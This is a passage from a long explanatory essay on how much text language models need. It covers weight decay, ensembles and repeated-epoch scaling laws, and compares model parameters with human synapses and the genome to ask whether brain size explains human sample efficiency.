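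They started with ordinary settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. With too many epochs, the models overfitted, and their loss on unseen text rose while their loss on the training text kept falling. The best number of epochs was only four or eight. Adding parameters also soon stopped helping. A tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75 nats.

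Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. At every training step, weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps enlarging it. Patterns that recur throughout the text do this more than the details of a single passage. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. Each size had to be tuned separately, because the larger models did not reliably beat the smaller ones when all of them used the smallest model's weight decay.

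To the four losses, the researchers fitted

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term is the loss that a larger model could still remove. It comes to 0.35 nats for 150 million parameters, 0.04 nats for 1.4 billion and 0.003 nats for 14 billion. An infinitely large model would therefore beat the 1.4-billion-parameter one by only about 0.04 nats.

The exponent of 1.02 is about three times the one in the Chinchilla equation. Making a model ten times larger removes about 90 percent of this size term, compared with 55 percent under Chinchilla. Performance therefore improves faster with model size than the Chinchilla equation predicts, but it also levels off much sooner.

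The researchers converted each loss into the amount of text that ordinary training would need to match it. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as ordinary training on 2.09 times as much text, and the estimate for an infinitely large model is 2.29 times. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would therefore help only as much as adding about 10 percent more text.

The researchers advise taking these limits "with a grain of salt." They fitted the formula's three constants to only four model sizes, although repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02 nats. They also noticed only after finishing most of the experiments that the largest model had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. If having fewer layers held the largest model back, the true limit could be lower.

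Gwern had already noticed a hint that researchers could overlook the value of weight decay. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that a training method with an improved form of weight decay pulled ahead only about 80 percent of the way through a run. Kim and colleagues saw a similar delay with strong weight decay. The loss fell more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower, so anyone who compared the runs halfway through would have picked the wrong setting.

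### Several models beat one large one

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement from ensembles. They trained several models of the same size on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of passages, and averaged the models' predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each, or 900 million in total, did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

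As more 300-million-parameter models are averaged, the loss approaches 3.34 nats. It approaches 3.27 if each model trains for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Each model then overfits slightly, but different models make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of these mistakes. If both the number of models and their size could grow without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17 nats.

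Kim and colleagues favor an earlier explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li. A passage often contains several clues to what comes next, any one of which is usually enough to predict it. A single network tends to learn only some of these clues, but networks trained separately learn different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of the clues.

This gain depends on separate training as well as on the total number of parameters. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one network, and the result beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. A larger network trained in the usual way may therefore not learn what an ensemble of the same total size does. (Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the ensemble, can keep most of the benefit at a lower running cost.)

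An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. For infinitely many, infinitely large models, the estimated multiple rises to 5.17, which already includes the 2.29-fold saving from weight decay and model size.

The same methods helped a trained model learn more mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three math tests, while one model trained with conventional settings on all 73 billion tokens of the collection averaged 39.2 percent. The ensemble therefore needed at least 17.5 times less data, but much of this improvement came from correcting the conventional settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent, and the ensemble added the rest. Strong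 weight decay didn't help. Before these experiments, the Llama model had also been trained on far more general text than any person reads.

### How much text a capable model would still need

To see how the limits change with more text, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each training method, they fitted

L = E + A / D^α

where D is the number of unique tokens. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the irreducible loss E was between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. Because the curves have nearly the same shape, a better method saves about the same proportion of text at every scale. It doesn't make the loss fall faster as text is added.

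With middle values for the constants, the limit for combining size and ensembles is about

L = 1.92 + 0.86 / D^0.235

with D in billions. This gives a loss of 3.4 nats for 100 million tokens and 2.8 nats for 1 billion, the two ends of the human budget.

Kim and colleagues don't report the loss of a capable model on their text, but extending their curve for ordinary training to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens gives a target of about 2.15 nats. The best method would need 5.17 times less text to reach that loss. That is **about 270 billion tokens**, or 270 times the largest human budget. The Chinchilla equation gave a minimum of 190 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's loss. The new target is somewhat harder to reach because ordinary training in these experiments could use several epochs and whichever model size worked best.

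The estimate extends the curve almost a thousandfold beyond the largest amount of text tested, so a small change in the target changes the estimate greatly. A target 0.1 nats easier would take about 60 billion tokens, and one 0.1 nats harder would take about 3 trillion. Even the easier target would take far more text than a human lifetime of words.

### What repetition adds and what it costs

These methods all depend on reading the same text many times, which the Chinchilla equation doesn't cover. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a version for repeated text in which each extra epoch adds less than the one before, until further epochs add essentially nothing. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that four epochs are almost as good as the same amount of new text. But their formula can't describe a model that gets worse with repetition, and they left out most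 of the runs in which this happened.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for as many as 16 epochs. Their simplest formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / [U × (1 + R)]^β + P × R × N / U

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and P is a constant that measures how badly the training method overfits. Repetition has two opposite effects here. It shrinks the data term as if the repeated tokens were new, but it also adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. More detailed versions of the formula fit better and make the penalty grow even faster.

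With the penalty included, the best choice is a larger model trained for fewer epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the Chinchilla equation, which treats repeated text as new, gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten epochs. The new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower loss, 2.88 nats compared with 3.02.

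Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent, but only when the model trained on the same text more than once. In single-epoch training, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every compute budget. This supports Gwern's objection, because researchers who train for one epoch and want the best result for their compute would reject a setting that saves text.

Strong weight decay also made extra computation useful. With 250 million unique tokens and ordinary weight decay, the researchers doubled the computation and, following the formula, increased the model's size from 700 million to 3 billion parameters. The loss rose slightly, from 3.13 to 3.14 nats. With strong weight decay, the same increase in computation lowered the loss from 3.08 to 3.01 nats.

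If the penalty formula held at every size, repetition would be useless for a sufficiently large model. As N grew toward infinity, so would the penalty for even one extra epoch, and the model should therefore read its text only once. The single-pass floor of the Chinchilla equation would then apply again.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) traced this odd result partly to poor settings. Lovelace and colleagues had used the same weight decay for every model size within each set of runs, so their largest models had too little. Baron's team searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of epochs. In the rule they fitted, a model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times as much weight decay, and doubling the number of epochs requires about 1.6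 times as much.

They also added a term for the number of models in an ensemble. Treating an ensemble as a single model with the same total number of parameters fitted the results poorly, because a larger model overfits faster, while adding models usually reduces overfitting.

On 100 million tokens, the older approach reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, with 10¹⁹ operations, and more computation raised the loss. The new approach reached 3.27 nats with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. If Kim and colleagues' data curve applies to this text, the total improvement of 0.15 nats is roughly what training on 1.6 times as much text would achieve.

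With more computation, the new approach at first calls for larger models and more epochs. Both then level off, and nearly all further computation goes into training more models. Within the range that Baron and colleagues could predict well, a developer with a fixed amount of text and plenty of computation would do better to train several moderately sized models than one enormous one. They fitted their rules to models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so a much larger size could conceivably be better.

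### Large models lose more when text is scarce

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens raises the loss more for larger models. If size and data acted separately, as in the Chinchilla equation, the increase would be the same for every model. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on each of four amounts of text between 100 million and 400 million tokens, and tuned the settings for all 20 combinations. A small model can't make full use of the extra text, so removing it does less harm than it does to a large model.

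Their formula, called SoftQ, couples size and data much as the one from Videau and colleagues does:

L = E + [A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the model passes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. When one of the two terms is much larger, it almost completely determines the loss.

To test SoftQ, the researchers fitted it to the runs with 100 million to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla equation. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results much better, with a typical error of 0.008 nats compared with 0.040. Those results come from independent runs, which makes it more likely that the interaction is real.

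For an infinitely large model, SoftQ becomes

L = 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125

with U in billions of tokens. On 100 million tokens, this gives a loss of 3.31 nats. The researchers' 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 3.35, so infinite size would again improve the loss by only about 0.04 nats, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

The two studies agree about size, but their estimates of how much text a capable model would need differ greatly. To reach a loss of 2.15 nats, an infinitely large model would need about 5 billion tokens according to the SoftQ curve and 270 billion according to Kim and colleagues' curve. The losses are not directly comparable, since those of Xu and colleagues are lower for the same amount of text. Lowering the SoftQ target by that difference raises its estimate to about 30 billion tokens.

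Most of the disagreement comes from the irreducible loss, which is only 0.3 nats in SoftQ and about 1.9 in the other curve. When this value is low, the loss keeps falling steadily as text is added, so the last improvements take much less text. SoftQ's value seems implausibly low for text as unpredictable as web pages. Four amounts of text between 100 million and 400 million tokens can't determine it well, because the losses there are still far above either value. The estimate of 5 billion to 30 billion tokens is therefore very optimistic, though it shows how much the requirement depends on an untested part of the curve. Even this estimate is 5 to 30 times the largest human budget.

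Xu and colleagues also got a little more from the same text by training the model, at each step, on both a normal passage and a copy with random tokens hidden. The model has to predict the next token in both. Hiding part of the passage makes it harder for the model to rely on memorized details. The improvement grew from 0.006 nats for the smallest model to 0.03 nats for the largest, even though all the models had strong weight decay. At 200 million to 400 million tokens, the method helped as much as having **1.28 to 1.34 times as much text**.

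The effect on tests was less clear. The largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rose from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would get 50. Its score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose by about two points.

Hiding tokens comes from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text instead of always predicting the next token. Earlier studies found that these models did better than next-token models when trained on repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with ordinary weight decay, where a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 nats and a next-token model of the same size reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42, which are about equal because the diffusion figure is an upper bound. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from giving the next-token model too little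 weight decay.

### What the tenfold and thirteenfold records measure

The largest savings in data come from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a challenge to reach the lowest loss on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, ten times as much data.

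The standard model is a different baseline from the one Kim and colleagues used, which was ordinary training with the learning rate, model size and number of epochs already tuned for a small amount of text. When a reader in a Hacker News discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun* asked why the challenge used code optimized for fast training, the reply was that this code also uses data more efficiently than the program it came from. Still, a tenfold gain over one baseline and a fivefold gain over another don't show that one method is twice as good.

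The most recent result is from *q0* (June 2026), which trained 1.8-billion-parameter models while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. A high rate moves a model away from its current solution, and a falling rate lets it settle into another. *q0* saved a copy of the model at the end of each two-epoch cycle, training each later copy partly to imitate the one before it. It then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the most useful copies. Two 128-epoch runs produced 128 copies in total.

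The paper compares *q0* with an ensemble of eight models trained separately for 32 epochs each, the same total of 256. The ensemble reached a loss of 3.05 nats and a tenfold data saving over nanochat, a conventional training program. With 256 epochs, *q0* reached 3.00 nats and a twelvefold saving. With 960, it reached 2.99 nats and a 12.9-fold saving, so it was only about 1.3 times as data-efficient as the ensemble, which already had strong weight decay. The paper also reports a 4.6-fold reduction in epochs, which saves computation rather than text.

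| Method | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues | 2.09 measured, 2.29 limit | Tuned ordinary training |
| Ensemble, Kim and colleagues | 3.75 measured, 5.17 limit | Tuned ordinary training |
| Hidden tokens, Xu and colleagues | 1.28 to 1.34 | Training with strong weight decay |
| Slowrun ensemble, Q Labs | 10 | Standard model |
| *q0* with 960 epochs | 12.9 | nanochat |
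| *q0* with 960 epochs | About 1.3 | Ensemble of eight models |

The resulting models are still weak. The best version of *q0* answered 49 percent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice school science test on which guessing gets about 25 percent. That version's data saving was 16-fold when measured by average scores on three tests instead of by loss.

### Combining the savings

Two savings can be multiplied only if one was measured on top of the other or if they work independently. Most of these savings overlap. The 12.9-fold record for *q0* already includes strong weight decay and ensembles, the methods behind Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold limit. It also includes most of the benefit of model size, because its models have 18 parameters per token. The better tuning that Baron and colleagues describe makes weight decay and ensembles work better, so its benefit overlaps with the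 benefits of those methods.

Hiding tokens is the most promising way to save more, because Xu and colleagues measured its effect in models that already had strong weight decay. Multiplying their 1.3-fold saving by the 2.29-fold limit for a single model gives about threefold. They did not test hiding tokens with ensembles, and the combined effect could be smaller because both methods reduce the harm from memorization. If the full benefit carried over to *q0*, the total saving would be about 17-fold.

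The gap between Chinchilla and a person is much larger, at 1,400- to 14,000-fold. If a 17-fold saving held at that scale, and Chinchilla used text about as efficiently as nanochat, the saving would reduce Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. The Chinchilla equation allows a sevenfold saving for a model of infinite size. Applying that as well would count much of the benefit of size twice, and would still leave 12 billion tokens, which is 12 times the largest human budget and 120 times the smallest.

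Starting from an overtrained model gives a similar result. An infinitely large model needs 90 billion tokens to match the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a 17-fold reduction, again with some double counting, would cut that to about 5 billion.

This supports the narrower of Patel's two conclusions in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that adding parameters to current models can't close the gap. He allowed that an infinitely large model might need only a tenth as much data. But when a 1.4-billion-parameter model already learns well from 200 million tokens, making it infinitely large seems to reduce the data it needs by only about another 10 percent. His broader conclusion, that people are on a different scaling curve, is harder to test. So far, better training has shifted the curve by a roughly constant factor without making it steeper. Matching people would take a much larger shift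 or a different kind of curve.

Gwern is right, however, that the Chinchilla equation doesn't limit what better training can do. Weight decay and ensembles are old techniques, and Q Labs used them to cut the data needed tenfold after only a few weeks of work on Slowrun. The experiments give no reason to think 12.9-fold is the most anyone will achieve. They also support part of his case for large models. With 200 million tokens of training data, extra parameters were useless or harmful under ordinary settings but helped with enough weight decay.

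None of the experiments tests his proposal, which is to train models with trillions of parameters at very high learning rates on carefully selected text. *q0* has one similar feature, a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, but its models are about a thousand times smaller. The largest single model in any of these studies had 5 billion parameters, and Lovelace and colleagues trained it with ordinary weight decay.

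Gwern's idea draws on double descent, in which performance gets worse as a model grows and then improves again. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model size, the loss leveled off without this rise and fall. That agrees with theory for simpler models and gives some reason to doubt that a second improvement would appear at larger sizes. But their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and a formula fitted to models that small can't rule out a change at several trillion. Gwern himself asks whether a language model with 100 trillion parameters, about one for every connection in the human brain, would work at all.

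## Comparing the answer with the human brain

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes and then rejects the argument that a model with ten or a hundred times as many parameters as today's largest might learn as efficiently as a person. People learn from a lifetime of words with a brain that has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal one another. Experience changes a synapse's strength much as training changes a parameter, so each synapse might count as one parameter. Patel puts the largest language models at roughly 5 trillion parameters.

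The human brain learns from a lifetime of words on about 20 watts of power, so such efficient learning is physically possible. That doesn't show that size is the reason for this efficiency, because a brain also differs from a language model in its circuits, how it learns and what it inherits.

### Counting synapses and parameters

Published counts of synapses vary about tenfold. *More than MACs* (2025), a comparison of brains with computer hardware, uses 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1 quadrillion synapses. The LessWrong essay that argues that size is one cause of the gap uses 150 trillion.

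A much lower number is also possible. About 70 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and most of them receive only about five synapses each. The cortex, the outer layer that handles most language and reasoning, has about 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, it would have 16 trillion to 160 trillion synapses. The low end is only slightly more than the number of parameters in the largest language models.

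The sizes of those models are uncertain too, because the leading American developers don't publish them. The essay uses a rumored figure of 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, twice Patel's figure for the largest models. Both are outside estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes how to estimate a model's size by testing how many obscure facts it can recall and inferring how many parameters it would need to store them. But recall also depends on how often each fact appeared in the training data.

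If the brain has 150 trillion synapses and the largest language models have an estimated 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, the brain is 15 to 30 times as large. That comparison counts the whole brain, including the parts that control breathing and balance. The two best-known language areas take up roughly 6 percent of the cortex. If they also have 6 percent of the synapses, they have about 9 trillion, which is close to the estimated size of the largest models. However, those two areas alone are probably too small a comparison, because understanding a sentence about a hot stove also draws on what a person knows from sight and touch.

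### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

A synapse could be worth many parameters if neurons do more than add up their inputs. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) tested this by training artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons. Each network received the signals arriving at a neuron's synapses and had to predict, to the millisecond, when the neuron would fire. A network with one hidden unit was enough for the simplest textbook neuron, which adds its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A detailed simulation of a cell from a rat's cortex required seven layers with 128 channels each.

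Most of the extra complexity came from a type of receptor whose response depends on the voltage around it, so the effect of one synapse depends on which of its neighbors are active. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' institute, ELSC, equates one such neuron with 600 to 900 ordinary artificial ones.

The seven-layer network had 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. The simulated cell had 1,278 inputs, so the network used about 7,200 parameters per synapse. At that rate, a brain with 150 trillion synapses would correspond to about 10¹⁸ parameters. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), which argues for building hardware for enormous models, suggests that human-level intelligence may take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹.

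Later work showed that most of that multiplier of 7,200 came from using a network poorly suited to the task. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with a network designed to work more like a neuron, with memories that fade slowly. This network reached the same accuracy threshold with about 53,000 parameters. A version that first added up neighboring inputs, as a neuron's branches do, needed only about 8,000, or six per synapse.

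Even six parameters may be too many, because some of them describe the physics of this type of cell and could be the same in millions of neurons, whereas a scaling law counts values that a model learns individually. The brain also may not use all of a neuron's complexity. Byrnes points out that engineers need a 22-parameter formula to describe a real transistor, although a computer uses the transistor only as an on-off switch. Nobody has run the reverse experiment of measuring how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network.

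Storage capacity gives a ratio closer to one. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues compared pairs of synapses in rat brain tissue, each pair made by one nerve fiber on the same branch of another cell. The two synapses in a pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small enough to allow at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits per synapse.

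In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it only by memorizing it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on very small networks and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. These measurements are not quite equivalent to the one for synapses, because the 4.7 bits are what a synapse could hold, while the 3.6 bits are what training stored in a parameter that takes up 16 or 32 bits of computer memory.

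The abilities of existing models suggest that a synapse may be worth less than a parameter. OpenAI's Whisper has fewer than 2 billion parameters and transcribes speech nearly as well as a person. The brain's hearing areas take up about 7 percent of the cortex, which would give them trillions of synapses, though they also handle music, voices and the direction of sounds. Gwern makes a similar point about GPT-3 in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. If each synapse were worth a thousand parameters, GPT-3 would be less than a 500,000th the size of a brain, but he doubts that it knows less than a 100,000th as much.

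One parameter per synapse is therefore a reasonable middle value, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### What the scaling law predicts for a brain-sized model

If the Chinchilla equation holds, it matters very little how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. The table starts with a compute-optimal model of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters and enlarges it to the size of a brain with 150 trillion synapses, using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

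| Parameters per synapse | Brain's size compared with the largest models | Reduction in text for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.4- to 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 15 to 30 times | 3.9- to 4.5-fold |
| 6 | 90 to 180 times | 5.2- to 5.6-fold |
| 7,200 | 108,000 to 216,000 times | 7.0-fold |

A model with one parameter per synapse would need **about a quarter as much text** as one of today's largest models to perform as well. Suppose today's model has 5 trillion parameters and trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is about the compute-optimal amount and within Patel's range. The brain-sized model would be 30 times as large but would still need about 22 trillion tokens, or 22,000 times the largest human budget. The LessWrong essay uses the same equation to argue that size helps explain human learning, but by that equation size explains only a small part of the gap between the amounts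 of text that models and humans need.

This shows that the brain doesn't follow the Chinchilla curve, but its size may still matter. The equation describes one kind of network under ordinary training, and a different kind of learner could benefit far more from being large.

The separate scaling curve that Patel proposes for people could differ from Chinchilla's in two ways. The brain might need a fixed fraction of the text that a model needs at every level of ability, or its errors might fall faster than a model's as it takes in more text. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) puts the brain's advantage at about 10,000-fold and argues that even a small increase in the exponent could greatly reduce the cost of training. In the corrected equation, the data term shrinks as D^−0.37, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 540 times as much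 text, but would take only 23 times as much if the exponent were twice as large.

### What animals and injuries suggest about size

Comparing brains of different sizes could show whether size still matters at 100 trillion synapses. The Chinchilla equation implies that it should hardly matter. Having a finite number of parameters would add only about 0.006 nats to the loss of a 150-trillion-parameter model, and halving that number would add less than 0.002 more.

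Some evidence fits that prediction. Gwern notes that people can recover remarkably well after losing large parts of the brain, even an entire hemisphere, if the loss happens early in childhood. He adds that brain volume has a surprisingly small effect on intelligence among healthy people.

Other evidence suggests that size does matter. A chimpanzee's brain is less than a third the size of a person's and is built in much the same way, yet chimpanzees don't learn human language. Gwern says that searches for major new mutations behind the human brain have failed. Some neuroscientists describe it as a scaled-up primate brain. If the difference in size is responsible, the brain's curve must still be steep where the Chinchilla curve is almost flat. But smaller genetic changes could also be responsible, and Gwern thinks that chimpanzees are often closer to people in ingenuity than their brains would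 suggest.

Large-brained animals also take a long time to grow up, which is puzzling if size makes learning more efficient. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, explains this with the scaling laws. The computation needed to fully train a model grows as the square of its size, so a brain twice as large would need four times as long to mature, or 60 years instead of 15. He expects a person with such a brain to lag behind others for the first 40 or 50 years.

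The calculation overstates the delay. A brain with twice as many synapses performs about twice as many operations a second, so it would need only twice as long. More importantly, Gros asks how long a larger brain takes to use its full capacity, whereas sample efficiency depends on how soon that brain reaches the level of an ordinary 15-year-old. Larger language models reach a given level after less text. Long childhoods are therefore compatible with efficient learning, but they aren't evidence for it.

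### Gwern's proposal for a different way to train

Gwern thinks the brain's size matters because its way of learning makes use of that size. In his account, ordinary training quickly takes a network to the nearest set of parameters that predicts its text well. That solution relies heavily on memorized passages and statistical shortcuts. A better solution, based on the rules that produced the data, may exist much further away, but ordinary training stops before the network reaches it.

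He suggests changing four things together:

- The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. He argues that a network this large has smooth paths between distant solutions, where a smaller one would get stuck.
- The learning rate would repeatedly rise very high and fall again, as in *q0*. Gwern calls each jump to a new solution catapulting.
- Strong regularization, a general term for penalties and other methods that discourage memorization, would make it harder for the network to return to a solution based on memorized details.
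- The training text would be small, varied and heavily filtered, at around 100 million words, so that the network sees few near-duplicates and has to learn many skills at once.

The idea comes partly from grokking, which researchers discovered in small networks trained on arithmetic. A network first memorizes its training problems, so it answers all of them correctly but fails almost all new ones. After much more training that seems to bring no improvement, it starts to solve the new problems too. Weight decay makes this more likely. The network's parameters, which at first stored a memorized list, now encode a working method of arithmetic.

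Gwern argues that this would explain several odd facts about people. They forget most of what they read, while a language model can sometimes repeat a page it saw once. Children develop in spurts, with periods of new mistakes before a new ability, much as a network's loss jumps when the learning rate rises. People are also hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In his view, all of this comes from trading memorized detail for better generalization.

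The main weakness is that very large networks have a lot of room to memorize. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full, and only then begin to memorize less and generalize more. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters could store about 90,000 times the information in a billion tokens. Those tokens would never fill it, so generalization would depend entirely on the learning rate and regularization. The experiments on small amounts of text also showed no sudden leap in generalization once weight decay was well tuned.

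Gwern proposes a test that doesn't need a giant model. Researchers would collect very hard arithmetic problems, perhaps the hardest 0.1 percent, and train small models on arithmetic with many different learning-rate schedules. They would measure errors on the hard problems rather than average scores, since a model that has memorized common cases might do better on average. They would then check whether any schedule makes those errors fall faster as training grows, which would show up as a change in the scaling law's exponent. They could also examine the network's parameters to see whether it had learned a real method of arithmetic. Gwern also suggests training small image classifiers in this way and checking whether they become much harder to fool.

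A positive result would show that training can change the curve, which no experiment on 100 million to a few billion tokens has done. It wouldn't show that a brain-sized network is necessary. To show that, someone would have to train models with trillions of parameters in the same way and find that they needed much less text than smaller ones.

### How brains differ from language models

Byrnes calls the size explanation, that brains are like 100-trillion-parameter language models, "a story that hangs together", but thinks it is wrong because brains work so differently. People keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's parameters normally stop changing after training. A language model learns to produce text directly from examples of what people wrote, whereas a child who hears a sentence still has to work out how to say it. Byrnes adds that the small circuits repeated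 across the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

He particularly emphasizes model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings respond and then practices by predicting the results of actions it hasn't taken. Existing versions can learn quickly though they are far smaller than a brain. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, had only about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human benchmark score on 15 of them. But it did very badly on some others, such as the detective game *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 points and the human benchmark was about 70,000. Many of its failures came in games where a player must explore for a long time before earning a reward, and where it helps to already know what doors and keys are for.

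The LessWrong essay accepts much of this. It agrees that today's language models lack model-based learning, and it treats size as one of several causes, along with prior knowledge, inherited rewards and the way developers choose to train. It disagrees with Byrnes mostly about how much computation better learning would need. The essay predicts that most ways of learning more from each example will take more computation, while Byrnes expects that a better learning method would need far less than today's models use.

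### What the genome could supply

The main alternative to size as an explanation for how people learn from so few words is that they don't start from scratch. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain before birth, while a new language model starts with random parameters. On this view, a lifetime of words is enough because much of the learning already happened through evolution.

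The genome is too small to contain a trained brain, though. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to store. That comes to **about 750 megabytes** for the entire body. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size if each letter takes a full byte.) DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take about 800 gigabytes even if each parameter were stored in only 4 bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a record of 100 trillion synaptic strengths would take about 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times what the genome can hold.

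But 750 megabytes is more than enough for a learning rule, a general plan of which regions connect to which, and a set of rewards. Patel himself suggests that evolution found the brain's equivalent of training settings and goals. A short description can also produce useful behavior. Some animals walk within hours of birth, so their genomes must specify most of what walking requires.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) shows that a compact bias can help a language model. Before training a network on real text, they trained it on 160 million tokens generated by cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The patterns contained no words or facts, and a program that generates them would fit easily into a genome. The network then learned real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random parameters. It also did better than a network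 that had first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Evolution, however, would have to have found biases that help thousands of times as much.

Inherited rewards may help as well. Some games give a player no points until after a long series of correct moves, so a system that learns only from points may never begin to improve. DeepMind's Agent57 also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, though with far more practice than a person would need. Curiosity could help children learn in a similar way. Byrnes doubts that rewards account for much of the gap and thinks the learning method matters more.

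Patel objects that evolution can't explain why a model needs so much data for each new skill even after its general training. That is a good argument against inherited knowledge as the explanation, since general training should eventually replace such knowledge. It is a weaker argument against an inherited learning rule, which would keep helping a person learn new skills throughout life.

Gwern objects that human babies seem to inherit very little. They take more than 5,000 hours to learn to crawl, and he considers the search for specialized mental abilities encoded in human genes a complete failure. But an inherited bias that helps with learning wouldn't necessarily produce any skill at birth. Training on cellular automata, for instance, helped the network learn language faster without teaching it any language.

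### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of size would be to train models from 1 billion to several trillion parameters on the same billion tokens, tuning the settings separately for each. If size is the main cause of human learning efficiency, the text needed to reach a given loss should keep falling sharply as the models grow. If that amount stays about the same, as it seems to above about a billion parameters, size alone can't explain human learning. Repeating the test with Gwern's training method would show whether size starts to help under that method.

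If the brain's efficiency comes instead from inherited structure or better learning methods, a much smaller model could also learn efficiently. To test the role of inherited structure, researchers could give a model a starting bias that fits in less than 750 megabytes and contains no knowledge copied from a trained model, then train it on a billion tokens. If it came close to Chinchilla's abilities, a brain-sized network would be unnecessary. Similarly, Byrnes's explanation would gain support if a new algorithm on modest hardware could learn to drive from as much experience as a teenager has.

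The effects of the learning rule and of inherited structure are hard to tell apart, because the genome supplies the learning rule too. One way to separate them would be to combine the new rule with many different random starting networks. If it worked about equally well with all of them, the rule would explain most of the result. If it worked only with a particular wiring plan, the inherited structure would matter too.

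Children who have had a brain hemisphere surgically removed have about half the usual number of synapses but the same kind of genome and learning rule as other children. Researchers could record how much speech they hear and how quickly they learn new words, and compare both with other children. If they needed much more speech to reach the same vocabulary, that would suggest that the size of a human brain still affects how much speech it needs to learn words. The comparison would have to account for the disease that led to the surgery, which often damages the remaining hemisphere too.

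## Working out what such a model would cost

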